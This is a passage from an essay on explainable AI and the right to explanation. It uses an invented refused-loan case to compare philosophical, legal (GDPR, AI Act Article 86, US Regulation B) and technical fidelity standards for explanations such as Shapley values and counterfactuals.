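Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" may want to know what produced the refusal or what justifies it. Philosophers make a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out whether he has the disease explains why he donates but doesn't justify it, because he could go to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

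The refused loan example has the same gap. Its two counterfactual explanations, one about loan length and one about recorded sex, are equally accurate and have the same form. Most people would accept loan length as a ground for refusal and reject sex, but the explanations themselves don't show this difference. To conclude that the bank wronged her, the woman must add the premise that a lender may not count an applicant's sex against her. She needs the same premise to draw that conclusion from a Shapley value of 0.20 for sex.

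Full transparency isn't enough either, because a rule can be visible to everyone and still be indefensible. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors but also lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars.

Babic and colleagues conclude that what matters to decision subjects is a right to justification rather than explanation. Part of their case is that post-hoc explanations don't do what they are supposed to do. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model around one applicant's case and reports that model's weights as the explanation. Because the linear model approximates the complicated model only near that case, the next applicant gets different weights, and neither applicant learns how the complicated model works. People expect motivating reasons from such a method, but Babic and colleagues think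 it supplies normative reasons at most. They also deny that these are good reasons, because a technical procedure for approximating a model doesn't reliably pick out what matters morally. They extend the criticism to SHAP.

The objection applies less easily to counterfactual explanations. As Buijsman (2023) notes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, these correctly identify changes that would alter the model's output, even though they don't make the model transparent. They come from running the bank's model rather than imitating it. The woman can know that her sex made the difference even if the model has no motives.

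Justification also cannot simply replace explanation. Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal, in which the higher court reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and normally ignores what actually led her to the decision. If the bank defended its refusal this way, it could say that long loans are riskier and that a careful lender limits them. That is a respectable reason for refusing a long loan, but it isn't why this applicant was refused, since a man asking for the same loan would have got it. A reviewer who looked only at the quality of the stated reason would miss the discrimination.

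As a safeguard, Babic and colleagues would also examine the pattern of outcomes. In one of their examples, an algorithm puts fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty young, healthy black patients in the queue for a kidney, and they doubt that anyone could justify this. Comparing men and women who asked for the same loan would expose the bank in the same way. They also allow for a rule that a patient's race must never enter into the decision. But nobody can check whether an institution has followed such a rule without finding out what produced its decisions. In cases of discrimination, then, the decision subject needs a true account of what made the difference as well as the reasons for thinking it acceptable.

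### One principle, different wordings

John-Mathews holds that ethical principles don't vary with the audience, so a sexist decision should be recognisable as sexist whoever reads the explanation. Babic and colleagues support the claim about principles, arguing that slavery was wrong however many people approved of it at the time. They also criticise the Moral Machine project for drawing moral conclusions from the most common answers people gave about whom a self-driving car should save. By the same reasoning, a bank can't make a discriminatory loan refusal acceptable by finding an audience that doesn't mind it.

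The letter may need different wording for different readers. Kasirzadeh separates explanations, which she takes to track true facts, from interpretations, which depend on what the audience already assumes. For the refused loan, the principle is that a lender may not hold an applicant's sex against her, and the fact is that the bank would have approved a man with the same file. Both are the same for every reader. But a statistician might see the problem in a line that reads "recorded sex: +0.20", which another reader would take for a technicality.

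Discrimination is harder to recognise when a decision relies on a proxy. Grant and colleagues suggest that shopping at certain online stores can be so closely tied to race that an employer shouldn't use it in hiring. A rejected applicant who reads that her shopping habits counted against her won't recognise racial discrimination unless she knows who shops at those stores. The employer would have to explain the connection to her.

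The "whoever reads it" requirement is also too demanding if recognising a decision as sexist includes disapproving of it. If a reader believes that banks are entitled to treat women as worse risks, the bank can make sure he learns that sex decided the case, but even the plainest wording may not make him object. A workable standard would specify what every reader must be able to find out and let the wording be adapted until each reader can, since some detect discrimination more readily than others.

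### Doubts about the duty to explain

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation we have moral reasons to want is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. A duty to explain would be odd if nobody could possibly give the explanation, but the bank chose its model. If it could have used a points table, its inability to explain the complicated model is a reason not to use that model, and doesn't release it from the duty. Checking outcomes would also be useful and might well catch this bank, but such checks concern groups, so the woman still wouldn't know whether to ask for a shorter loan or file a complaint.

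Robbins (2025) raises a different doubt in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, arguing that the techniques of explainable AI have no moral value. If somebody can check an output independently, an explanation adds nothing of moral importance. When an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will do a biopsy, after which it hardly matters which edge pattern the algorithm picked up. But nobody can independently check whether a job candidate is "good" or whether a loan application deserved refusal, so people have to evaluate the considerations behind the decision. Robbins thinks that post-hoc methods can't reliably supply these. He compares using one to asking outsiders to work out why a hiring committee chose someone without ever speaking to the committee. The model may also rely on a proxy for race made up of so many features that no human would recognise it.

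The woman has grounds to complain if even one true counterfactual shows that changing only her recorded sex would have changed the decision, however obscure the model's internal patterns are. Robbins is right that no post-hoc explanation can prove a model free of discrimination, but the woman's complaint doesn't require that proof.

Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that explanations are valuable to the bank's employee. On their view, moral duties hold between people who share reasons with each other and could in principle change places, as a loan officer and an applicant could. An officer who approves an opaque recommendation can give no reason except that the AI recommended it, and she becomes an instrument of the system. With an explanation, she can adopt the reasons as her own or reject them. Brand and Nannini admit that this depends on the explanation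 being truthful, so their argument doesn't remove Robbins's worry about accuracy. He proposes avoiding opaque models wherever people need to understand the decision. That is compatible with a duty to explain, but the bank would have to fulfil the duty with a transparent model.

Robbins argued that demanding explanations makes machine learning pointless, because to judge whether a model used acceptable considerations, we must already know which ones are acceptable, and we could then write them into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to state a rule for making it. For instance, we can tell whether someone drives well but can't write down exactly how to drive. Babic and colleagues add that a law school could agree to consider only grades and test scores and still need a model to find the best way to combine them.

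Finally, Zerilli objects that all this asks more of machines than of people. Psychologists have cast serious doubt on how well people know their own reasons, and a loan officer who does know hers may not report them honestly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and London, another critic whom Buijsman discusses, concludes that we should judge algorithms by their tested results too. Buijsman answers that a doctor who can't explain how a drug works can still explain why she prescribed it, and the algorithms in dispute make or support decisions like hers.

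Grant and colleagues accept much of the comparison with people. If there is reason to suspect that human deciders will rely on inadmissible evidence, that counts against using them too. But they point out that the bank could use a transparent model instead of an opaque model or an opaque officer, and they cite research in which simple models often predict better than human experts and about as well as opaque models. The bank could also discover more easily that a transparent model counted sex. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Vredenburgh doesn't need a double standard, because her argument also covers decisions made without an algorithm, such as the arrest of Josef K. If the bank replaced its model with a loan officer who followed the same rules, it would still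 owe the woman an account of those rules and the reasons for them.

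## What the law requires an explanation to say

Some decision makers have a legal duty to explain, whatever its moral basis. Courts have interpreted these duties, and a lender that ignores them risks fines or lawsuits. They are the most developed normative standards for explanations, so they show how far such a standard determines which explanation the bank must send. Two EU laws and one body of US law cover a refused loan. In the notices below, recorded sex and loan length are the only inputs to the bank's model.

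### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has special rules for decisions that a company makes by automated means alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks about such a decision is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Article 22(3) usually entitles her to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

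None of these provisions uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract.

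A phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain the logic of the assessment, the firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

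In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough. The firm gave CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already complied. CK then went to the Vienna administrative court. It noticed that the information she had received indicated that her credit standing was very good, and so couldn't have described the assessment that lost her the contract.

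The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the expert added a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU what "meaningful" information must contain, whether it must let the person verify its accuracy, and what happens when it includes trade secrets or other people's data.

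The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The main purpose is to let the person give their view and contest the decision effectively, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must meet this duty even if the system is complex.

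The explanation must let the person understand which of her personal data the system used. The court disagreed with the expert about the formula, holding that merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet the standard. Neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judgment also comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. For profiling like CK's, it states that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Supporters of counterfactuals can fairly cite this passage, but it gives only one example of what a national court might accept. The formal ruling at the end doesn't mention the example, and no part of the judgment requires a counterfactual.

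The GDPR requires an explanation to describe the procedure actually applied, so a false explanation breaches it, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or rule that CK must be able to check the explanation herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person affected may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

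Other people's results are often the best evidence of discrimination. The woman in the loan example would have an easier case if she could see how the bank treated men who asked for long loans. Under this judgment, she may have to persuade an authority or a court before she sees those records.

### The notice under the GDPR

If the bank's system refuses her automatically, the bank could answer her request like this:

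> Our automated system refused your application. It used two pieces of information: your recorded sex (female) and the length of the loan you asked for (long). It estimated a probability of 0.80 that you would not repay, and we refuse every application above 0.55. We would have approved you if you had asked for a short loan, which would have lowered the estimate to 0.40, or if your file had recorded you as male, which would have lowered it to 0.50. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, give us your view and contest the result.

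The bank's lawyers might want to delete the sentence about a male applicant, but they would have to keep recorded sex in the list of inputs, because the explanation has to show which personal data the system used. The shorter-loan message, which scored well in the invented user test, therefore doesn't meet the legal standard on its own. But the judgment doesn't set how many variations a company has to describe, so the lawyers could offer the list of inputs with only the counterfactual about loan length.

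The better argument is that the explanation must include the variation that gives her the strongest ground for contesting the decision, since the explanation exists so that she can contest it. Still, a court would have to infer this from the explanation's purpose, because the judgment doesn't state it as a rule. Even the shortened notice would improve on the shorter-loan message, since a reader who sees sex among the inputs can ask how it affected the decision.

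The GDPR alone doesn't settle whether the bank wronged her. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, but recorded sex is not one of them. She would have to rely on EU equal treatment law, which prohibits a lender from treating her worse because of her sex.

Many lenders buy their scores from another firm, as CK's phone company did. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already held that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (see the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). A bank therefore can't avoid these rules just by having an employee pass on a refusal that an outside score has in effect determined.

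### The AI Act and its uncertain start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

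This right doesn't depend on the decision being fully automated. Suppose a loan officer reads the model's estimate, looks through the file and makes up her own mind. The GDPR right might then not apply, but Article 86 could. It is only a fallback, however, as it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The bank could write:

> A loan officer refused your application after reading a risk estimate from an AI system. Our rule is to refuse applications with an estimate above 0.55, and the officer had no other reason for refusing yours. Your estimate was 0.80. It would have been below the limit if you had asked for a short loan, or if your file had recorded you as male.

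Because Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, the limit of 0.55 is arguably a main element even though it isn't part of the model. The officer's role matters too, because the applicant will want to know whether anybody considered her case or merely confirmed the computer's answer. But the Article doesn't define "main elements" or give a method for finding them.

The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR also applies to Article 86, so the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. It would have to cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how it used them to reach the result. On this interpretation, the bank would have to mention sex. BEUC is an interest group, and its paper asks for official guidelines to make this clear,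 so the paper is evidence only of what the Article could mean. An academic commentary published by AlgoSoc expects less of Article 86, which it describes as lingering in the shadow of the GDPR right.

It is also hard to say when the bank has to comply with Article 86. The AI Act has a general start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, shows no change to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general start date unchanged. On the plain wording, then, the right in Article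 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

Two other provisions make that less certain. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. But Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

Article 111(2) is a bigger problem for the applicant. If a high-risk system is already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers its operators only if they significantly change its design afterwards. The Omnibus tied this exemption to the new date, so it now covers systems that go into use before December 2027. Because the exemption refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, a bank could claim that it needn't give explanations under Article 86 for its existing model, perhaps for years. The recital on the exemption is mostly about giving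 manufacturers time to meet design and certification requirements, which is a reason to read the exemption more narrowly. But the wording supports the bank's reading, so the Omnibus may have delayed the right to an explanation for existing systems without changing Article 86.

The GDPR right doesn't have this gap. The EU has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

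### Principal reasons in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must give the principal reasons. Referring to internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

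According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

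For the refused loan, the notice would be shorter than the European ones:

> We have refused your application for credit. The principal reasons are the length of the loan you requested and your sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on the basis of sex, among other grounds. The federal agency that enforces this law for our bank is named below.

The notice's third sentence shortens a statement that lenders must include. It gives an applicant who doesn't know the law the premise she needs to see that the refusal wronged her. By sending this notice, a bank would admit wrongdoing, so no bank that understood it would send it. A bank that drafted the notice honestly would have to stop using sex as an input, and that change may help applicants more than the notice itself.

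The problem remains after the input is removed if something else in the file is correlated with it. Suppose the model marks applicants down for interruptions in employment, which are more common among women because many take time off to raise children. The notice would then give "length of employment" as a reason. That reason is accurate and specific, and the lender doesn't have to add that the factor mostly affects women. The European notices might not reveal this either, because they list the data the system used but not what those data are correlated with.

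The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the principal reasons for its decision. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among people who only just passed, or below the average among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The two methods can disagree even on the simple points table from the loan example, where being recorded as female costs 1 point, a long loan costs 2, and the bank refuses anyone with 3 or more:

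- The applicants who only just passed are men with long loans, who have 2 points. The woman has as many points as they do for loan length, and 1 more for sex. Sex is therefore the only reason for the refusal.
- Suppose half of all applicants are women and 40% of applicants ask for long loans. The average is then 0.5 points for sex and 0.8 for loan length. The woman is 0.5 above the average on sex and 1.2 above it on loan length, so loan length comes first.

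For a table that adds up points, these differences equal the Shapley values, with either the average person who just passed or the average applicant as the baseline. Under the commentary, the lender can therefore choose either baseline. With only two factors, the bank would probably have to name both under the second method. With dozens of factors and room for about four reasons, sex could be the first reason listed under one method and not be listed at all under the other.

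The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As the law firm Krieg DeVault puts it, the CFPB's position was that a creditor can't justify breaking these rules by claiming that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the sample forms that many lenders use for their notices, which offer a checklist of common reasons.

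Neither circular is still in force. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes the circular on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules, policy statements* (2025) lists the one on sample forms as withdrawn.

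The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Neither contains an exception for complicated models. The bureau regards guidance as generally non-binding and as creating no substantive rights, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB rescinds dozens of regulatory guidance documents in major regulatory shift* (2025). On that view, withdrawing guidance can't take any rights away. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, and considers many of them useful there. Applicants have lost the regulator's clear public warning to lenders. The bureau was also cutting back its enforcement at the time, so a bank with an opaque model has less to fear from it than in 2022.

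### What each method would satisfy

None of these laws names a technical method, but they don't treat all methods alike:

| Explanation | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US principal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table that the bank uses to decide | Yes, if its reader can follow it | Yes, if the notice adds the system's role | Yes, once the bank picks out the principal reasons |
| Shapley values | Possibly, with a plain account of what they mean | Possibly, with the same addition and the system's role | Useful for ranking the factors, but the notice needn't include the numbers |
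| Counterfactual about loan length alone | Probably not | Probably not | No, because it omits a principal reason |
| Counterfactuals about loan length and sex | Probably | Probably, if the notice adds the system's role | Yes, because they name both factors |

The entries for the two European laws are judgements about how a court would probably apply general words. For instance, the CJEU objects to formulas that people can't understand, which doesn't rule out the points table because using it only requires adding small numbers. But the table qualifies only if the bank uses it to make its decisions. A table made afterwards to imitate those decisions doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. It might also name factors that the bank never scored, which would be a problem under United States law.

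Shapley values are the hardest case. They can show which data the system used and roughly how much each contributed, which is part of what the GDPR requires. But the woman's value of 0.20 for sex wrongly suggests that the bank would have refused a man too. An explanation that misleads an ordinary reader about her own case is hard to call intelligible, even if the arithmetic is correct. The bank could solve this by adding that a man would have got the loan, but that counterfactual would then provide most of the explanation.

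These laws also require less than some philosophers think people are owed. Vredenburgh thinks the decision maker should give the main reasons in favour of its rule. Under the guidelines that the CJEU quotes, a company should tell people about the rationale behind the decision "or the criteria relied on". Because of that "or", the bank can probably state its limit of 0.55 without defending it. In the United States, it can name loan length as a reason without explaining why longer loans are riskier.

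The GDPR standard is partly empirical, since the bank could test whether applicants find a notice intelligible. But a notice that every applicant understood would still breach the GDPR if it described a procedure that the bank hadn't used.

### Flexibility or convenience

The openness of these laws is arguably sensible. A points table with five conditions and a neural network with thousands of inputs need different kinds of explanation, and a law that prescribed Shapley values would exclude better methods invented later. The American duty has lasted through several generations of credit scoring partly because it requires reasons rather than a particular technique. The European standard is also specific enough for judges to apply, since they can ask whether a particular explanation enabled a particular person to contest the decision.

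On a less friendly interpretation, the law lets the organisation with the most to hide choose how to explain itself. The bank can choose the baseline, which variations to describe, and which elements of the decision count as the main ones. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warned about this kind of discretion in both the American notices and the newer technical methods. BEUC fears that without guidelines, the right in Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

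CK's case is good evidence for the second interpretation. She had a final court ruling in her favour, and the authority responsible for enforcing it still accepted an explanation that seems to have contradicted the facts. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after that ruling, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month. Most people would have given up, and someone given a plausible explanation about loan length might never have brought a challenge.

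The two interpretations are compatible if they concern different choices. The bank can choose between a sentence, a table and a chart, or adapt the wording to its customers, with little harm, but letting it choose which decisive factors to mention is much more dangerous. The American rule against leaving out a principal reason comes closest to separating these choices, although the lender still has some say in which reasons count as principal. A stricter rule could leave the method open and require the bank to tell an applicant whenever changing her recorded sex alone would have changed the decision. None of the three laws contains such a rule, though a court could derive something like it from the purpose of the GDPR right.

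## The case for judging an explanation by its accuracy about the model

The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the explanation has to be accurate. Accuracy is one legal condition among several, but many computer scientists treat it as the main test of an explanation. They consider an explanation good if it correctly describes what the model computes, regardless of whether users like it or what ethics demands. They call this accuracy "fidelity" or "faithfulness".

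Like an ethical or legal standard, a fidelity standard is set before any user sees the explanation, and a survey can't overturn it. But people can apply it without deciding what the bank owes its applicants, so an accurate description passes whether the model is discriminatory or fair.

### Models that are their own explanation

The surest way to get an accurate explanation is to use a model that people can read. Rudin argues that organisations should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining a complicated model afterwards. Many post-hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could use it instead of the original. An imitation that matches the original's decisions in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them.

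Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica confused COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a model that only approximated it. ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may not use race, and its scores may be related to race only through age and criminal history.

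She compares COMPAS with a transparent three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar error rates, although COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

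The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. The first of the three rules uses sex as a factor. A 19-year-old man can see this immediately, which is an advantage, but the fidelity standard gives him no reason to object to it.

The usual reply to Rudin is that good transparent models aren't always available. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team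 gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, that finding the best short model can be computationally very hard, and that many organisations lack the staff to do it. A firm that charges for each prediction could also lose its profits if customers could apply a simple three-rule model themselves.

She proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. She expects little difference in accuracy on structured data such as loan files, so the reply is weaker for the bank than for a hospital that analyses scans. But if the best points table were slightly less accurate than the opaque model, somebody would have to decide how much accuracy to give up,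 and the fidelity standard can't settle that.

Her argument about imitations doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which come from running the bank's own model. She has other doubts about them, including that they leave out relevant information that isn't in the database.

### Deleting the important inputs

An organisation that keeps a complicated model needs a way to measure the fidelity of its explanations. If the explanation is a second model that imitates the first, the organisation can count how often their predictions agree. For an explanation that ranks inputs by importance, the most common method is a deletion test. Removing the top-ranked inputs should change the prediction a lot if the ranking is right.

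To see how this works, add two inputs to the invented bank's model, the applicant's debts and her income. The model can't run with an empty field, so "removing" an input means replacing it with the value of a reference applicant. Here he is a man with a short loan, no debts and a good income, and his estimated risk is 0.20. The woman's debts add 0.06 and her income adds 0.04. Sex and loan length have the same effects as before, so her estimate is still 0.80. Three explanations rank the inputs differently:

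| Ranking, most important first | One removed | Two | Three | All four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length, sex, debts, income | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.285 |
| Sex, loan length, debts, income | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.310 |
| Debts, income, loan length, sex | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.485 |

A lower average means that the prediction fell sooner, so the explanation counts as more faithful. The third ranking scores worse because it puts two trivial inputs first. The other two get almost the same score, although one puts the woman's loan length first and the other puts her sex first. The loan-length ranking scores slightly better because removing that input first lowers the estimate more.

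The result also depends on the reference applicant. If the bank replaces him with an otherwise identical woman, removing sex changes nothing. The best ranking is then loan length, debts, income, sex, with an average of 0.335, compared with 0.460 for the ranking with sex at the top. The bank could truthfully report that it had tested its explanations for fidelity and that the best one ranked sex last.

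Researchers have tried many variations. An insertion test starts with the reference applicant and restores the inputs one at a time. Another test, called Remove and Retrain, trains a new model without the top-ranked inputs, so that the model isn't tested on half-replaced files unlike its training data. But the test then partly measures the new model, and the bank made its decision with the old one.

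### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic check for methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. They ran each method on a trained network, then replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and ran the method again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the highlighting describes what the trained network learned, it should change substantially.

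Two of the methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced the same highlighting however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and that highlighting looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, even though the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Looking at the pictures was therefore a poor way to judge the methods.

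In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the check depends on the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Passing is also weak evidence, because even a method that got every input's importance backwards would give different explanations after someone scrambled the weights. The check is more useful for rejecting explanations. If the bank scrambled its model and its letters still gave loan length as the reason, the letters could not have been describing the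 model.

### The axioms behind Shapley values

Instead of testing an explanation afterwards, researchers can lay down conditions in advance and look for a method that meets them. Shapley values come from this approach. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists the four classic conditions, or axioms, which in plain words are:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline.
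- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** an input that never contributes anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies all four axioms. The original two-input loan example shows why. The 0.50 to be divided has three parts: 0.10 that appears whenever the applicant is recorded as female, 0.20 that appears whenever the loan is long, and 0.20 that appears only when both are true. Linearity lets us divide each part separately. The dummy axiom assigns the first part entirely to sex and the second entirely to loan length. The two inputs play identical roles in the third part, so symmetry and efficiency give each 0.10. The only possible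 division is therefore 0.20 for sex and 0.30 for loan length. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the same reasoning for any number of inputs.

Anyone who accepts the axioms and the baseline has to accept the values, even if every applicant hates them. This argument doesn't rely on user tests or deletion tests.

The axioms aren't ethical standards, though, even if people often call the result a "fair" division. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that Shapley wanted to divide a payout among the players in a cooperative game. Players may have a claim to their share, but an input such as loan length has no claim to credit for a prediction. The applicant does have a claim, but doesn't appear in the axioms. Symmetry even requires the calculation to treat sex and loan length alike whenever they contribute equally, although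 a lender is allowed to consider only loan length.

The axioms are also open to dispute on mathematical grounds. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no clear reason why importance should add up, especially when inputs interact, and questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a different axiom, that two inputs should get matching explanations as they become duplicates, and proves that exact Shapley values can violate it.

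The dummy axiom seems the safest. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls it natural that an input the model never uses should get zero. Whether it gets zero depends on how the calculation fills in missing inputs. Suppose a bank deletes sex from its model but keeps gaps in employment, which are more common among women. If the calculation fills in employment gaps without regard to sex, sex gets zero. If it fills them in from the records of similar applicants, knowing that the applicant is a woman raises the expected number of gaps, so sex gets a share. Both results are Shapley values, but they give opposite answers about whether sex played a part.

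### Methods and metrics that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models, and 21 of them had seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist had seen two explanations that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

The researchers then applied six methods to several models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, they compared how each pair of methods ranked the seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because that dataset has twenty inputs.

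Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right if they answer different questions. For example, one may measure how the prediction reacts to a tiny change in the input, while the other compares the applicant with a baseline. But people often use such methods as if they answered the same question. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

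The metrics meant to settle such disputes also conflict. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, scored 17 methods with 20 metrics of fidelity, stability and simplicity. They checked whether metrics for the same quality ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. On images, the metrics usually agreed about some methods, including a version of SHAP. For four others, they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. The benchmark contains images and three-dimensional scans and shapes but no loan files, so these rates may not carry over to credit. The same opportunity for abuse still exists in credit, because a developer can choose the metric on which its method looks best, and a bank can choose the method whose explanation it prefers.

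### What the numbers can't establish

Better metrics wouldn't remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well a user can infer from attribution values how the model would respond if one input changed, for example whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk. The limit applies to every method that meets the efficiency axiom and a version of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

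A model that uses only income shows the problem. Suppose it predicts a risk of 0.60 for one applicant and an average of 0.40 across all applicants. The values must add up to the difference, so income gets 0.20. It gets 0.20 whether earning a little more would lower or raise this applicant's risk, because the value also depends on applicants whose incomes are far from hers.

For neural networks and other flexible models, the theorem states that any conclusion a user draws from such values satisfies

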